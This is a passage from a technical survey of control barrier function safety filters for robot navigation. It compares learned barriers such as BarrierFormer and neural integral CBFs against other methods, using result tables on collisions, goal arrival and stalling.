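So far the filter has had the position of every obstacle. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to build its barrier from what its sensors detect, and the barrier changes as the robot moves. If the robot rounds a corner and detects a box, $h$ can drop from well above zero to below zero in a single step. The forward-invariance proof doesn't cover such a jump, because it assumes the filter can predict the next value of $h$.

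One protection is to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible space. With a sensor range of 5 metres and a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the speed limit is about 4.5 metres per second, which holds only for stationary obstacles. An obstacle hidden behind a corner may be much closer than 5 metres when it comes into view.

Measurement errors also reduce the space that a cautious filter can treat as free. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide has to pass through a one-metre gap, and each edge of the gap may be 20 centimetres closer than measured. Allowing for both errors leaves 60 centimetres, so the robot has no clearance and the filter won't let it through.

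Derajić's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, deals with irrecoverable states near newly detected obstacles in unknown and dynamic environments. *Reachability analysis* can identify these states, but it is too slow to repeat for every new view. Derajić therefore computes many solutions in advance and trains a neural network to produce a barrier from the robot's current observations.

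The network doesn't learn the whole barrier. It learns only a correction $c(s)\ge0$, which reduces the measured distance $d(s)$ to account for the robot's motion:

$$h(s)=d(s)-c(s).$$

The predicted safe set can't include any part of a detected obstacle, where $d$ is negative, however inaccurate the network is. But if the correction is too small, the barrier still classifies some irrecoverable states as safe. It also can't account for obstacles that the sensors miss.

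For moving obstacles, Derajić learns a barrier for one robot and one obstacle, then combines as many copies as there are obstacles. Barriers that are valid for each pair can still conflict, as in the example with three cars. In simulations and hardware experiments with ground and flying robots, the learned methods avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed barriers, especially with moving obstacles and short prediction horizons. A later method in the thesis produces candidate barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables, more than the thesis's earlier grid-based calculation could handle.

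*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) uses the robot's recent history instead of a single view. Its network receives the last 12 observations, each including 32 laser distance readings, and the actions between them. It outputs a correction to a simple controller that drives toward the goal. During training, a learned barrier checks six predicted steps, and an optimizer calculates corrections for the network to imitate. After training, the network runs without a filter, so it has no guarantee of safety.

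Looking ahead made a large difference here too. On the simplest of the three simulated systems, 84 percent of runs had no collisions when training checked only one step ahead, while all 96 test runs had none when it checked six.

### Avoiding collisions and reaching the goal

A robot can avoid every collision by staying still, so a test among many obstacles has to report collisions and arrivals separately. Chauhan and Garg did this for a point with limited acceleration, a car and a small drone. The point and the car moved among eight obstacles, and the drone among six. In the table, "safe" means no collision, and "arrived" includes runs that reached the goal after a collision.

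| Method | Point: safe | Point: arrived | Car: safe | Car: arrived | Drone: safe | Drone: arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-RL, filter kept | 67.7% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 52.1% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| CoBL-Diffusion | 76.0% | 26.0% | 70.8% | 2.1% | 99.0% | 0% |
| ConBaT | 72.9% | 94.8% | 64.6% | 27.1% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| Model predictive control | 99.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
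| BarrierFormer | 100% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

CoBL-Diffusion, which generates whole sequences of actions, had the best safety rate on the drone task but never reached the goal. ConBaT, a network with a learned barrier, usually reached the goal on the point task but often collided. Model predictive control did about as well as BarrierFormer, but it needed an accurate model and full knowledge of the state, and took hundreds of times longer per decision.

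CBF-RL scored low partly because of the barrier that Chauhan and Garg gave it. Their barrier for the point lets it approach an obstacle at up to 2.4 units per second when it is half a unit away. The point can brake at only 1 unit per second squared along each axis, so in a head-on approach along one axis it would need almost 3 units to stop from that speed. CBF-RL might have scored much higher with a barrier that accounted for this braking limit.

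Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, address this by labelling states according to whether the vehicle can still escape. They learn a model of the vehicle's motion, then use it to simulate 22 emergency maneuvers from each training state. A state counts as safe only if at least one maneuver avoids the obstacle. Among states that looked safe by distance alone, this changed the label of 0.34 percent of those at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37 percent of those above 4 metres per second.

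The researchers' filter is *integral* because it corrects how fast the steering and acceleration commands change, not the commands themselves. This allows it to handle motion that is not linear in the action, such as that of a car with slipping tyres. The barrier constraints have slack, which lets them be violated, so the QP being solvable at all 74,590 recorded steps doesn't show that the car was safe.

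The filter was tested with a simulated racing car on 200 cluttered tracks that had not been used for tuning. The table shows the outcomes at 4 metres per second.

| Controller | Succeeded | Crashed or left the track | Stalled | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with a hand-derived barrier | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Planner with the learned barrier | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
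| Learned controller with the learned barrier | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

The hand-derived barrier assumed a simpler car without tyre slip or motor lag, and it made the planner much less safe. The learned barrier removed all 12 unsafe runs but added 11 stalls, so the number of successes hardly changed. At 3.5 metres per second, where the planner alone had one unsafe run, the filter removed it but reduced the successes from 172 to 166. Vamsi and colleagues list deadlock in front of obstacles among their unsolved problems.

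The decay rate also affects the trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the target. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) planned movements for a simulated seven-joint robot arm. A neural network compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, called a *latent* state. The planner changes these numbers step by step to bring the hand to its target, and a learned barrier corrects steps that would use up too much of the safety margin. A separate geometric simulator then checks the finished path for collisions.

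| Obstacle | Decay rate | No collision | Target reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | 0 | 88.2% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| One fixed position | 0.2 | 82.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| One fixed position | 1 | 58.4% | 99.0% | 58.0% |
| Four possible positions | 0.1 | 89.8% | 93.6% | 83.8% |
| Random position and size | 0 | 58.4% | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| Random position and size | 0.05 | 39.8% | 69.4% | 33.0% |

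At a decay rate of zero, the filter corrected 91 percent of the steps for the fixed obstacle and nearly froze the planner. At a rate of 1, it rarely kept the arm from its target, but many more paths hit the obstacle. Even the strictest setting didn't prevent every collision, because the barrier was an approximation and a step that looked safe in the latent space could produce an unsafe movement.

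### Learned barriers outside their training data

A learned barrier can quickly become less useful among random obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh trained theirs on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles. During use, the corrections took the planner to states unlike those in the training data, and the average barrier value before correction was $-0.28$. At a decay rate of 0.05, the condition then requires the planner to correct only 5 percent of the violation per step.

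They also point out that 15,000 training scenarios were too few for obstacles of any position and size. They propose collecting new training data with the corrected planner but have not yet tried this. On the fixed obstacle, the barrier had a success rate of 75.6 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for the best of 35 settings of a conventional collision classifier. But with random obstacles, their reproduction of an earlier planner with such a classifier succeeded in 70.5 percent of 1,000 scenarios, more than twice the barrier's rate.

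BarrierFormer handled unfamiliar scenes better, but it also became less safe in them. Chauhan and Garg trained the point and the car at a density of 0.5 obstacles per unit of area, then tested them at up to twice that density. They also enlarged the scene from 4 by 4 units to 6 by 6. Together, these changes raised the number of obstacles from 8 to as many as 36. Safety generally fell as the density rose, and at the same density it was generally lower in the larger scene, possibly because longer paths pass more obstacles. These tests compared only versions of BarrierFormer, so they don't show whether CBF-RL's safety would have fallen more.

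The point had no collisions in tests where it moved up to 20 percent slower or faster than in training. At the slowest setting, it reached the goal in only 80 percent of runs because time ran out. As random disturbances grew, the share of runs without a collision fell from 100 percent to 91 and then to 54. At the highest disturbance level, the point still reached its goal in 86 percent of runs.

Speed was the limit for the racing car. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lost grip and the effect of steering on the learned wall barrier changed sign. The filter then steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that a more accurate barrier would not fix this and that the filter would need a longer lookahead.
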